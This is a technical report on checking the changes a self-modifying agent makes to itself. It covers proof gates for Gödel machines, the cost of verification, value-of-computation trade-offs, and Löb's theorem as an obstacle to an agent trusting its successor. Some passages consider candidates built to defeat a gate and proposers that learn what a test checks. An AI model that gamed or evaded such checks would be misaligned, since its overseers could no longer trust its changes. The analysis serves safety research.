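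In richer logics, no program can calculate an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) points out that a program with such a limit could decide whether a statement has a proof by searching up to that length, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general. So if a Gödel machine has searched for a year without success, it has no general way to determine whether the proof is one day away or does not exist.

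These results describe the worst case. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, because formulas that arise in practice tend to have regularities a solver can exploit. NP-completeness means nobody should expect a search method that is fast on every input, but it can't be used to estimate how long the search will take for a particular planner.

Checking every case can also take a lot of computation. In Lu's program-repair experiment, the checker used a table of required outputs with 256 rows for eight inputs. With 40 inputs, the table would have about 1.1 trillion rows. Lu calls the checker efficient relative to the size of the table and says explicitly that this makes it exponential in the number of inputs.

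### Calculating an expected reward

A proof that a change raises expected reward also requires reasoning about probabilities. When everything is finite and known, the exact method that Moser and colleagues describe goes through every possible sequence of observations. With ten possible observations per step and 20 steps, there may be 10²⁰ sequences, which would take about 3,000 years to go through at a billion per second.

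A *Bayesian network* represents uncertainty more compactly. It is a diagram of uncertain facts, each with a table of probabilities that depend only on the facts that directly influence it. For example, a late delivery makes it more likely that a pallet blocks aisle 7, and a pallet there makes it more likely that the robot's camera detects an obstacle. *Inference* means calculating one fact's probability from such a diagram, usually given some observations.

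In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. His proof turns a satisfiability problem into a network. A fair coin represents each variable of the formula, and one more node is true if the coins satisfy the formula and false otherwise. The probability that this node is true is above zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

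An agent might settle for an estimate instead. If there are no observations to take into account, 10,000 simulated runs will usually give the probability of an event to within one percentage point. Estimating is harder when the agent has observed something unlikely, because almost none of the simulated runs will match the observation.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating a conditional probability to within a fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. For example, imagine a logical formula whose variables are set by fair coin flips, and an alarm connected to a switch that is on with probability 1/2. If the switch is on, the alarm sounds whenever the coins satisfy the formula. If the switch is off, the alarm sounds only if all of these coins, and seven extra ones, come up heads. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the switch is on is at least 128/129 if the formula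 can be satisfied and 0 if it can't, so even a rough estimate of that probability would reveal whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem.

The answer is 0 if no setting satisfies the formula, and at least 128/129, or about 0.99, if any setting does. An estimate within 0.4 of the answer would distinguish these two cases and therefore solve satisfiability.

In debates over whether human minds could be performing Bayesian calculations, researchers had often replied to Cooper's result by saying that minds only approximate them. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij answered in 2011 that approximation alone does not make the problem tractable, and that researchers also have to say which restrictions on the problem make it easy.

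Such restrictions can greatly reduce the computation needed. If a warehouse has 40 aisles, each either blocked or clear, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. But if the state of each aisle depends directly only on the aisle before it, the agent can work along the row and find the probability that the last aisle is blocked with about 160 multiplications. Exact inference is generally fast when the network is close to a chain or a tree, and it becomes slow when many facts directly influence one another.

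A gate can also avoid some of the inference, since its decision depends only on which program is better. The earlier proof about the robot's network needed only an upper limit on the chance that any one aisle is blocked, regardless of how blockages in different aisles are related. Moser and colleagues mention a similar shortcut for when exact comparison is impossible, in which the gate accepts a candidate only if an approximation shows that it is better by a known margin.

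### The labour behind a large proof

The best-documented large proof about practical software is for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, and a microkernel is one kept as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code always follows its specification.

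The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and its proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify another such kernel in 6 person-years. According to the project's website, Trustworthy Systems, the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, so there are about 27 lines of proof for each verified line.

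Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. They also acknowledge that the proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want. Still, the verification found 144 defects in the C code, many of them simple typing errors, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a second version of the kernel.

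For an agent that keeps changing itself, the cost of repairing the proof after each change matters more than the cost of the first proof. Klein and colleagues found that this cost varied widely:

- Small optimizations that did not affect the kernel's visible behaviour were always cheap to re-verify, and the effort was roughly proportional to the size of the change.
- A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.
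- Interrupts and a new memory system took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
- A new way for programs to reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it took about one person-year to verify.

The last change took a lot of work because it broke assumptions that much of the existing proof relied on. Most of the effort on seL4 had gone into more than 150 *invariants*, statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. A small change that violates a few of them can require new proofs for unchanged code.

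An agent could therefore expect to verify many local speedups with little effort, but to need far more for a change to its basic design. The person-years are a baseline from 2009, and programs that write proofs have become much better since then. Klein and colleagues also proved only that the kernel meets its specification, whereas the Gödel machine has to prove something much harder, that a change is better than anything its continued search would achieve.

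### Whether verification is hopeless

A gate may reject any candidate that lacks a proof, so it does not have to classify every candidate correctly. These limits therefore do not show that verification is hopeless.

A proof gate accepts only true improvements if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many others. A program could go through all possible proofs and list every pair of incumbent and candidate that the gate would accept. But no program can list all the true improvements, because an incumbent may score 0 by running forever, and there is no general way to confirm that a program will never stop.

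Because there are infinitely many possible programs, a gate could reject infinitely many good ones and still accept every improvement the robot's designers would ever have thought of.

The agent also chooses its own candidates, so it can limit itself to changes that it can prove. Suppose the incumbent is a simple rule that visits the shelves in aisle order. A network often finds shorter routes, but nobody can prove anything useful about it. The agent could propose a program that computes both routes and drives the shorter one. The proof that this program never plans a longer route than the incumbent takes only a few lines and doesn't depend on the network's weights, because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than either. The program takes up to half a second longer to plan, so the agent would need evidence about typical routes to show that the program saves time overall.

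*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a more formal example of how much it helps to know how a program is built. An agent tries to learn a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher about particular numbers. It knows that the rule depends in a simple way on a number's last three binary digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and receives the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. One gives 1 when exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and the other gives the third digit from the end. The rules disagree about the number 1, so the agent cannot safely stop consulting the teacher. If it asks about 1 instead of 6, the three answers determine the rule for every number, and it no longer needs the teacher.

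The guarantee depends on knowing in advance which three questions are enough. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of information from arbitrary code, but using it is straightforward when the designers supply it. Similarly, an agent that writes a program and its proof together knows why it expects the program to work, while a gate that receives only the code would have to recover that reason from the code.

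A restricted gate puts some programs beyond the reach of even a better search. In Lu's program-repair experiment, the agent could reach only 81 of the 2,187 programs when it was allowed to edit just the parts closest to the inputs. One of the excluded programs checks whether the first four inputs or the last four are all true. No search method could find it, because it requires an edit that the gate blocks.

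So an agent that has stopped improving may need a better search method or a gate that accepts more kinds of change, and its test scores alone are not enough to tell which. Lu calls the central result behind this distinction elementary. Lu's stronger limits depend on unproved assumptions about complexity, and Lu claims no bound on how fast agents can improve in practice.

### Preprints that claim stronger limits

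Some recent preprints are less careful. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five mathematical barriers as "an airtight case" that alignment, making AI systems do what people intend, is impossible, and claims that the barriers remain even if a small rate of error is allowed. A barrier that comes from undecidability or worst-case complexity cannot by itself show that alignment is impossible. Allowing errors does not help the randomized gates described above, but that result concerns a gate that has to judge all programs. It does not show that any particular system is unsafe or impossible to prove safe.

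In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a more detailed case that no system can be both fully general and verifiably safe over time. He calls a system fully general if it can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction.

For systems that don't change, Gumbau Mezquita relies on classical theorems, including Rice's and Boris Trakhtenbrot's. Trakhtenbrot's implies that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue against the suggestion that real computers escape undecidability because they are finite. But he grants that one can check any specific finite system by exhaustive search, although this may take far too long. The warehouse robot has one particular chip, so its designers don't need a guarantee for all finite machines.

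His main claim about self-modification is wrong as stated. He claims that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change. In his own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification turns each program into one that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. Every program is unsafe after this change, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe, but he assumes that this is already known.

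He also concludes that a guarantee can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes. This is also false. Suppose a modification depends on a program's answer for the input 0. If the answer is an even number n, the modification installs a program that answers n + 2 for every input. Otherwise, it installs a program that never answers. This modification meets the conditions of his theorem, since it makes some safe programs unsafe and leaves the program that never answers unchanged. But a system that starts by answering 0 for every input will then answer 2, then 4, then 6. A one-line induction proves that it changes at every step and remains safe forever.

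Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is sound but narrower than he suggests. For any verifier that only checks a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, he constructs a sequence of programs that behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a serious warning about test suites. He extends the result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that nobody can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a proof checker doesn't need to inspect every input. For example, it can confirm, without running the program, that a program which doubles whole numbers will always output an even number.

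He also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor would need its own supervisor. The theorem assumes that all the supervisors modify themselves. He defends this assumption by arguing that a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises, but a program can express any computation without ever changing its own code. The theorem does not cover a small, fixed proof checker.

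One of the practical remedies Gumbau Mezquita discusses requires the system to prove that an action is safe before taking it. The drawback, he writes, is that the system cannot take some legitimate, safe actions because their proofs are too complex. Sound but incomplete checks ordinarily have this limitation.

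## When checking is worth its price

A gate that requires proof rejects some good changes and uses computing time on proof searches that fail. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad change would do. If the harm is small, a check that takes less computation, or no check, may be better.

### Four ways to treat the same candidate

Suppose that, judging by past proposals, a new planner for the warehouse robot is good with probability 0.98 and bad with probability 0.02. A good planner gains 1 unit of utility and a bad one loses L units. Let one unit be the 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours of work, that the neural network would save over the robot's remaining 100,000 orders. The gate has four options:

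- It can accept the planner untested, for an expected gain of 0.98 − 0.02L.
- It can run a test that costs 0.05 (50 minutes), passes every good planner and catches 90% of the bad ones. The expected gain is 0.98 − 0.05 − 0.002L, or 0.93 − 0.002L.
- It can demand a proof. An attempt costs 0.3 (5 hours) and succeeds for half of the good planners and none of the bad ones, so the expected gain is 0.49 − 0.3 = 0.19, whatever L is.
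- It can reject the planner without looking at it, for a gain of 0.

| Loss L from a bad planner | Accept untested | Test | Demand proof | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.96** | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | **0.91** | 0.19 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.02 | **0.73** | 0.19 | 0 |
| 400 | −7.02 | 0.13 | **0.19** | 0 |
| 1,000 | −19.02 | −1.07 | **0.19** | 0 |

Accepting a planner without testing it is best until L reaches about 2.8, where a bad planner loses the robot about two days of work. Testing is best from there up to L = 370, or about eight and a half months of round-the-clock work. Above that, the gate should require a proof.

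The upper limit depends heavily on how good the test is. If the test caught only half of the bad planners, perhaps because the proposer had learned what the test checks, testing would be the best option only between L = 5 and L = 74.

Whether a proof is worth demanding also depends on the prover. The value of demanding one is 0.98s − k, where s is the share of good planners for which an attempt succeeds and k is the value lost by making an attempt. Lowering s from 0.5 to 0.25 with k at 0.3 makes this −0.055, and doubling k to 0.6 with s at 0.5 makes it −0.11. In both cases, rejecting a planner outright is better than attempting a proof. The gate should then test up to L = 465, where the value of testing falls to zero, and reject everything above that.

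In this example, raising the prover's success rate helps more than reducing the resources it uses. If proof attempts required no resources but still succeeded for only half of the good planners, the gate should switch from testing to proof at L = 220. If they still required 0.3 units but succeeded for 90% of the good planners, it should switch at L = 174. Most of the loss from requiring a proof comes from the good planners that the gate rejects. Proof is therefore worthwhile at lower stakes for changes that are usually provable, such as the small optimizations that the seL4 team could re-verify with little effort.

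### The value of a computation

These comparisons are instances of a general rule. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation*, where a computation is anything that might change the agent's beliefs before it acts. It could be a test run, a proof attempt, or a learned score for a code edit that nobody has run yet. Write b for the agent's present beliefs, b′ for its beliefs after computation c, and U(a | b) for the expected utility of action a given beliefs b. If the agent will act immediately after c, then

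VOC(c) = E[max_a U(a | b′)] − max_a U(a | b) − cost(c)

where E is the average over the possible results of c. The formula takes what the agent expects to achieve if it acts after seeing the result, and subtracts what it would achieve by acting now and the cost of the computation. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

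At L = 10, acting now means accepting the planner, which is worth 0.78. If the gate runs the test and follows the result, the expected value is 0.96 before the 0.05 deduction for running the test. The value of the test is therefore 0.96 − 0.78 − 0.05 = 0.13.

At L = 10, attempting a proof lowers the expected gain by 0.3 because the result doesn't change the gate's decision. Even if the attempt fails, the planner is still good with a probability of about 96%, so accepting it is better than rejecting it. A failed attempt justifies rejecting the planner only when L is above 24.5. The attempt is worth most at L = 49, where accepting the planner untested and rejecting it have the same expected gain.

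*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that an agent tends to stop too early if it values each computation as though it were the last. Suppose the new planner was slower than the old one on six of the first ten replayed orders. One more replay cannot put it ahead, so that replay seems worthless, but another twenty might well reverse the result. Russell and Wefald's full definition therefore includes what the agent can gain by continuing to compute in the best way after c, minus the cost of those later computations.

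Hay and colleagues prove that an agent that stops optimally performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the gain. At L = 10, knowing for certain whether the planner was good would raise the expected gain by 0.20, from 0.78 to 0.98. If each replayed order subtracts 0.001, a gate that stops optimally will replay at most 200 orders on average.

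A single decision can still take much longer. In one example, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. Each success cancels out a failure, so after 500 of each the agent knows no more than it did at the start. If another trial was worth running then, it is worth running now, because the agent cannot recover the time it has already used. Such long runs are very unlikely, but because of them even an optimal agent sometimes spends more time on a decision than the decision is worth.

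### The best program for the machine

To apply the formula, an agent has to estimate probabilities and expected utilities, and exact inference can take longer than the test the agent is evaluating. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) addresses this problem by changing what the designer optimizes.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which no real agent can do in a complex world because the calculation takes time. A chess program might eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian note that it could take 10⁵⁰ times too long. One could instead require the agent to choose the best sequence of computations for each decision, but making that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Their own standard, *bounded optimality*, applies to the whole program:

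l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E. A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one is the best. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one would score the most points in chess tournaments, counting games lost on time. It would still make bad moves, but no other program that fits on the machine would do better on average.

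The gate is part of the program, so the same standard applies to it. The bounded-optimal program for the robot may contain a gate that accepts some bad planners, if catching them would take more computing time than they waste. Like the Gödel machine's target theorem, bounded optimality is about the performance of whole programs. But a program can be bounded-optimal even if neither the program itself nor anyone else has proved that it is.

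Russell and Subramanian also show how to find the best program in simple cases, such as a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. The designers have a list of decision procedures, each with an expected quality q and a running time t. If there is a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each unit of time lowers the result's value by c, it runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. The comparison of the gate's options above uses this second rule.

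### Deciding how long to decide

An agent needs time to decide whether a test is worth running. It could first consider whether making that decision is worth the time, but that takes time too, and so on without end. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a version of this problem from the statistician Leonard Savage. According to expected utility theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π should first calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without leading to paradox.

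In Lipman's example, an agent can choose between $100 and a prize worth $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows these payoffs but not whether the number is prime. It could try to find out, but it doesn't know how hard that will be. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it doesn't know whether the book will help. Each way of reducing its uncertainty is another option that it is uncertain about.

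Lipman models this as a growing set of options. It starts with the actions alone, then adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. Even infinitely many of these steps are not generally enough to complete the set, because new procedures can draw on every level at once. But Lipman proves that if there is a limit on how much any single computation can reveal, continuing beyond these steps eventually produces a set to which nothing more can be added. This final set contains every way the agent could improve its view of its options. Lipman argues that the agent must then choose whichever option it perceives as best.

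The result shows that economists can consistently assume that an agent with limited reasoning uses the "optimal" procedure, meaning the one that looks best to the agent, even though the agent's perceptions may be badly wrong. Lipman says that the modeller carries out the construction and that the agent does not think through the infinite sequence. The theorem therefore doesn't give a robot a rule for when to stop testing.

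In practice, agents avoid the regress by following a stopping rule that they do not re-examine at every decision. Sometimes the designers can calculate a good rule in advance. Hay and colleagues study an agent that chooses between an option with a known success rate and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by a fraction c of the value of a success, an optimal agent never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 for c = 0.001. The time needed to calculate the complete rule grows only with the square of 1/c.

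When the designers cannot calculate a rule, the agent may be able to learn one. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes thinking as a game in which each move is a computation. Each computation changes the agent's beliefs and incurs a penalty for the resources it uses, and the final decision earns the reward. An agent can practise on many past decisions and then apply the resulting policy with little further thought.

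### When a simple rule predicts better

So far, this report has treated heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. A stronger case for them starts with Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted a standard of rational behaviour that organisms could meet with the information and computing capacity they have. He proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning that they set a good-enough level and take the first option that reaches it. A robot that satisfices might accept the first planner that saves at least half a second per order, without considering whether a better one will come later.

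Savage limited his theory to what he called *small worlds*, in which the agent can list every possible action, state of the world and consequence. A warehouse is not a small world if nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a new planner. An agent that calculates expected utilities from an incomplete list can get a precise answer that is wrong because of what the list omits.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex method even when computation is unlimited. One of their main examples is *take-the-best*, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The rule checks yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, from most to least reliable. It picks the city favoured by the first clue that differs between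 the two and ignores the remaining clues.

They report how this rule, take-the-best, compared with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight, in 20 studies from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best was more accurate on average when predicting new cases. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

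Their explanation divides a method's prediction error into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the error no method can remove. A flexible method can have little or no bias, but it also fits accidental patterns in its sample, so its variance is high. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented temperature record that follows a cubic curve. With 30 noisy observations, a quadratic curve predicts better than a polynomial of degree 10. Only the degree-10 polynomial could match the true curve exactly, but its higher variance outweighs this advantage.

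A gate that learns from experience may have equally little data. Suppose the robot has records of 30 past changes, four of which failed. A model that weighs 50 features of the code could fit all four failures and still predict the next one poorly. A rule that rejects any change to the wheel-control code might do better, even though it is obviously too crude.

Simple rules sometimes predict worse than more complex ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that uses more computation to order its clues, testing both in two artificial environments. Take-the-best predicted better in only one of them, and almost all of the difference in both came from variance. Whether a heuristic predicts well therefore depends on the environment and the amount of data, and an agent with little data may have trouble telling which kind of environment it is in.

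In the value-of-computation formula, free information never has a negative value, because the agent can always ignore it. The formula calculates this value from the agent's own beliefs and assumes that the agent updates them correctly. These results seem to contradict the formula because that assumption fails. A regression with too few data treats accidental patterns as real instead of ignoring them, which makes its predictions worse.

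In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the theory of optimal choice to heuristics. They define the best heuristic for a situation as the one, among those the brain can carry out, that maximizes the expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of using it. By this definition, satisficing can be the best strategy when gathering information is costly. A person who wants to win at least $5 and finds that the second of seven gambles pays between $5.50 and $9.75 has little reason to study the other five.

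This definition covers cases where a heuristic saves effort. To cover cases where it is also more accurate, Lieder and Griffiths relax the definition so that the best heuristic has to do well on average across all the environments consistent with what the agent has learned so far. If the agent has learned little, a simple rule may do best. They avoid the regress by attributing the optimization to evolution, learning and development, so that people rarely have to work out a decision rule on the spot.

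They say it is too early to know how closely people approach this ideal. In one series of perceptual experiments they review, people gathered more information before deciding than the optimal rule required. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that their article sometimes slides from proposing a method for researchers into claiming that people are resource-rational. The method is the useful part for robot designers, but they have no evolutionary history to rely on and have to find good heuristics themselves.

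### Choices that cannot be undone

Almost all of this evidence comes from choices that an agent makes repeatedly and can recover from. In the studies of take-the-best, a wrong answer about one city had no effect on the next question. Russell and Subramanian's method for finding the best program assumes that the world resets after each episode, as it does when a new letter reaches the mail sorter. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar assumption when they divide a life into separate episodes to derive the best heuristic for a single decision.

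Self-modification breaks this assumption because the successor carries the change into every later episode. The definition of bounded optimality still applies, since it covers everything that happens after the program starts, but the best program is difficult to find. A mail sorter can learn which procedure works best from a thousand misrouted letters, but an agent can't learn from repeated fatal changes how often to risk one. Even a small risk per change adds up if the agent accepts many changes.

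L is therefore the hardest number in the example to estimate, and it depends on whether the agent can reverse the change. Suppose the robot keeps a copy of its old planner, compares the two every evening and switches back if the new one is worse. If a bad planner wastes time but causes no damage, the robot can lose at most a day of work, so L is about 1.4 and the robot can accept new planners untested. L has no such limit for a change that disables the evening comparison, because the robot could not tell that it should switch back.

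## Trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules

A proof is the natural requirement for a change that the robot can't undo, and so far the main objection has been the time and computation needed to find one. Even if finding proofs took neither, there would be another difficulty. An agent that acts only on proofs will usually want its successor to do the same. To approve such a successor, it seems to need the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent can't prove that principle, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

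### A faster proof checker

Suppose the robot is a Gödel machine that spends half of every night planning routes and the other half checking pairs, each made up of a new program and a supposed proof that the program is better. It checks 1,000 pairs a night. The proposer offers a candidate whose checker is twice as fast but otherwise identical, so the candidate could check 2,000.

Schmidhuber expected speedups of this kind to be among the easier improvements to prove useful. The two programs reach the same verdicts on the first 1,000 pairs, but the candidate might then accept one of the other 1,000, and the robot has to show that this would do no harm. It can check any particular pair itself, but if it checked them all, it would be doing the work that the faster checker was supposed to take over. To avoid this, it needs a general guarantee that its axioms never prove a bad program good.

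The difficulty disappears if the candidate stops after the same 1,000 pairs and spends the saved time on routes, provided the robot can prove that extra planning time never makes its routes worse. The robot can therefore approve a speedup of its ordinary work, but it cannot justify in the obvious way using the speedup to make more decisions about itself. This informal argument shows only that a Gödel machine would need a less obvious reason to improve its searcher, not that it could never do so.

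### Approving what one cannot predict

The robot is attempting what researchers at MIRI call *Vingean reflection*, reasoning about a more capable successor without predicting its actions. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists it among the problems of designing highly reliable agents.

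A beginner at chess can be sure that a strong program will beat him without predicting any of its moves. If he could predict them, he could play just as well himself. Likewise, a robot that could list every change its successor will ever accept would have little use for the successor. The robot has to prove something about all of those changes together, for example that the successor's gate accepts none without a valid proof. It can establish this by reading the gate's code, but it runs into difficulty when it tries to conclude that the changes are good.

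### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "φ has a proof in T". Since T can represent proofs as numbers, □φ is itself a statement that T can reason about. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), one proof system trusts another about a statement φ if the first proves "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can trust itself only about statements it can already prove.

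The derivation uses three facts about T:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because it can check the proof line by line.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, because T can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

It also uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L is "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Gödel's method for constructing self-referential formulas guarantees that L exists. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ:

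1. T proves L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. T proves □L → □(□L → φ), since step 1 has a proof and T can join it to any proof of L.
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by splitting up the right-hand side of step 2.
4. T proves □L → □φ, because □L implies □□L.
5. T proves □L → φ, from step 4 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
6. T proves L, because L is equivalent to step 5.
7. T proves □L, because step 6 has a proof.
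8. T proves φ, from steps 5 and 7.

This holds for any statement φ. If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to "T has no proof of 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of the theorem, due to Andrew Critch, in which φ may mention the length limit k. If T can show, with one argument for all large k, that a proof of φ within the limit would make φ true, then φ has such a proof once k is large enough. In the paper's example, two copies of a program play a game, and each cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The bounded theorem shows that both searches succeed and both programs cooperate,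 even though each search succeeds only if the other, identical search does. For a single fixed limit, an agent could avoid the theorem by checking every proof up to that length, but this takes exponential time.

### How the theorem blocks approval

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the case of an agent with an untrusted proposer and a *fallback*, a default action such as "keep the present planner". The agent takes a proposed action only with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Suppose the proposed action is to install a candidate with the same design, and that the robot has already proved that the candidate's fallback is no worse than its own. The robot would like to reason as follows:

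1. The candidate will take either its fallback or some action *a* that comes with a proof in T that *a* is at least as good as the fallback.
2. If it takes the fallback, nothing is lost.
3. If it takes *a*, then "*a* is at least as good as the fallback" has a proof in T.
4. Therefore *a* is at least as good as the fallback.
5. Either way, installing the candidate does no harm.

Step 4 goes from □φ to φ, and the robot needs this step for every possible action because it does not know which one the candidate will take. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action, including driving into a shelf, is at least as good as the fallback. This is false unless the fallback is the worst thing the robot could do, so a T that proves only truths cannot prove it.

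An engineer who reads the same five steps will find them convincing because she believes that T's theorems are true, but the robot has only T to work with. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the 2013 paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle*. They were studying *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle that Moser and colleagues found requires a candidate built to defeat the gate, whereas the Löbian obstacle prevents the robot from approving a harmless candidate.

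Fallenstein and Soares identify a further problem for the Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing to run its current program. The current program uses proofs in a theory T to decide which rewrites to accept. T cannot prove its own consistency, and if T were inconsistent, the current program might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. They argue that the machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is better than continuing unchanged.

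If the designers added the missing principle to T as an axiom, the resulting theory would be inconsistent and prove everything. Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the problem without formal logic, in what they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent has to press a button once, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor tomorrow will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Each successor reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

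An agent based on ordinary set theory cannot complete this argument, so it falls back on pressing the button. The obstacle blocks a good inference and a disastrous one for the same reason, and any workaround must still block the disastrous one.

### Weaker axioms, and ladders that go up

The simplest way around this problem is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Start with T₀, the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A robot that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because Löb's theorem only prevents a consistent theory from proving that whatever it proves itself is true. After seven rewrites, the robot reaches T₀ and can't use the argument again.

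Each step down the ladder also loses some theorems. If ordinary arithmetic is at the bottom, the next theory up proves Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach 0, even though they may grow enormously first. Ordinary arithmetic proves this for each starting number separately, but not for all of them at once.

Fallenstein and Soares call this solution unsatisfactory, but it may be good enough for a robot with a known retirement date. If the robot has 100,000 orders left and makes at most one rewrite per order, it can start with T₁₀₀,₀₀₀ and never run out of theories. Its designers have to believe in a higher theory than they would otherwise need, but the assumption Fallenstein and Soares use to show that Tₙ is consistent covers every n. The ladder helps a Gödel machine less directly, because the machine's fallback is to keep running with its present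 theory, which it still cannot show to be consistent.

For an agent with no known last rewrite, Fallenstein constructed an infinite ladder of theories that goes up. Each theory proves only true statements and trusts the next one, so the agent never reaches the end. However, this trust covers only statements that something holds for every *t*, where a computer could check each case, such as "for every *t*, the robot has not driven into a shelf up to time *t*". Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can also take this form if later rewards count for less and everything in the sum is computable.

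An earlier sequence of theories by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff keeps its strength from one successor to the next, but each theory proves that ZFC contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes. A robot with this one false belief about set theory might still plan good routes, but nobody would choose such a theory as the long-term basis for its proofs.

### An unknown number of steps

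*Parametric polymorphism*, also by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, lets every successor use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. One of its axioms is that if κ is greater than 0 and a statement φ has a proof, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

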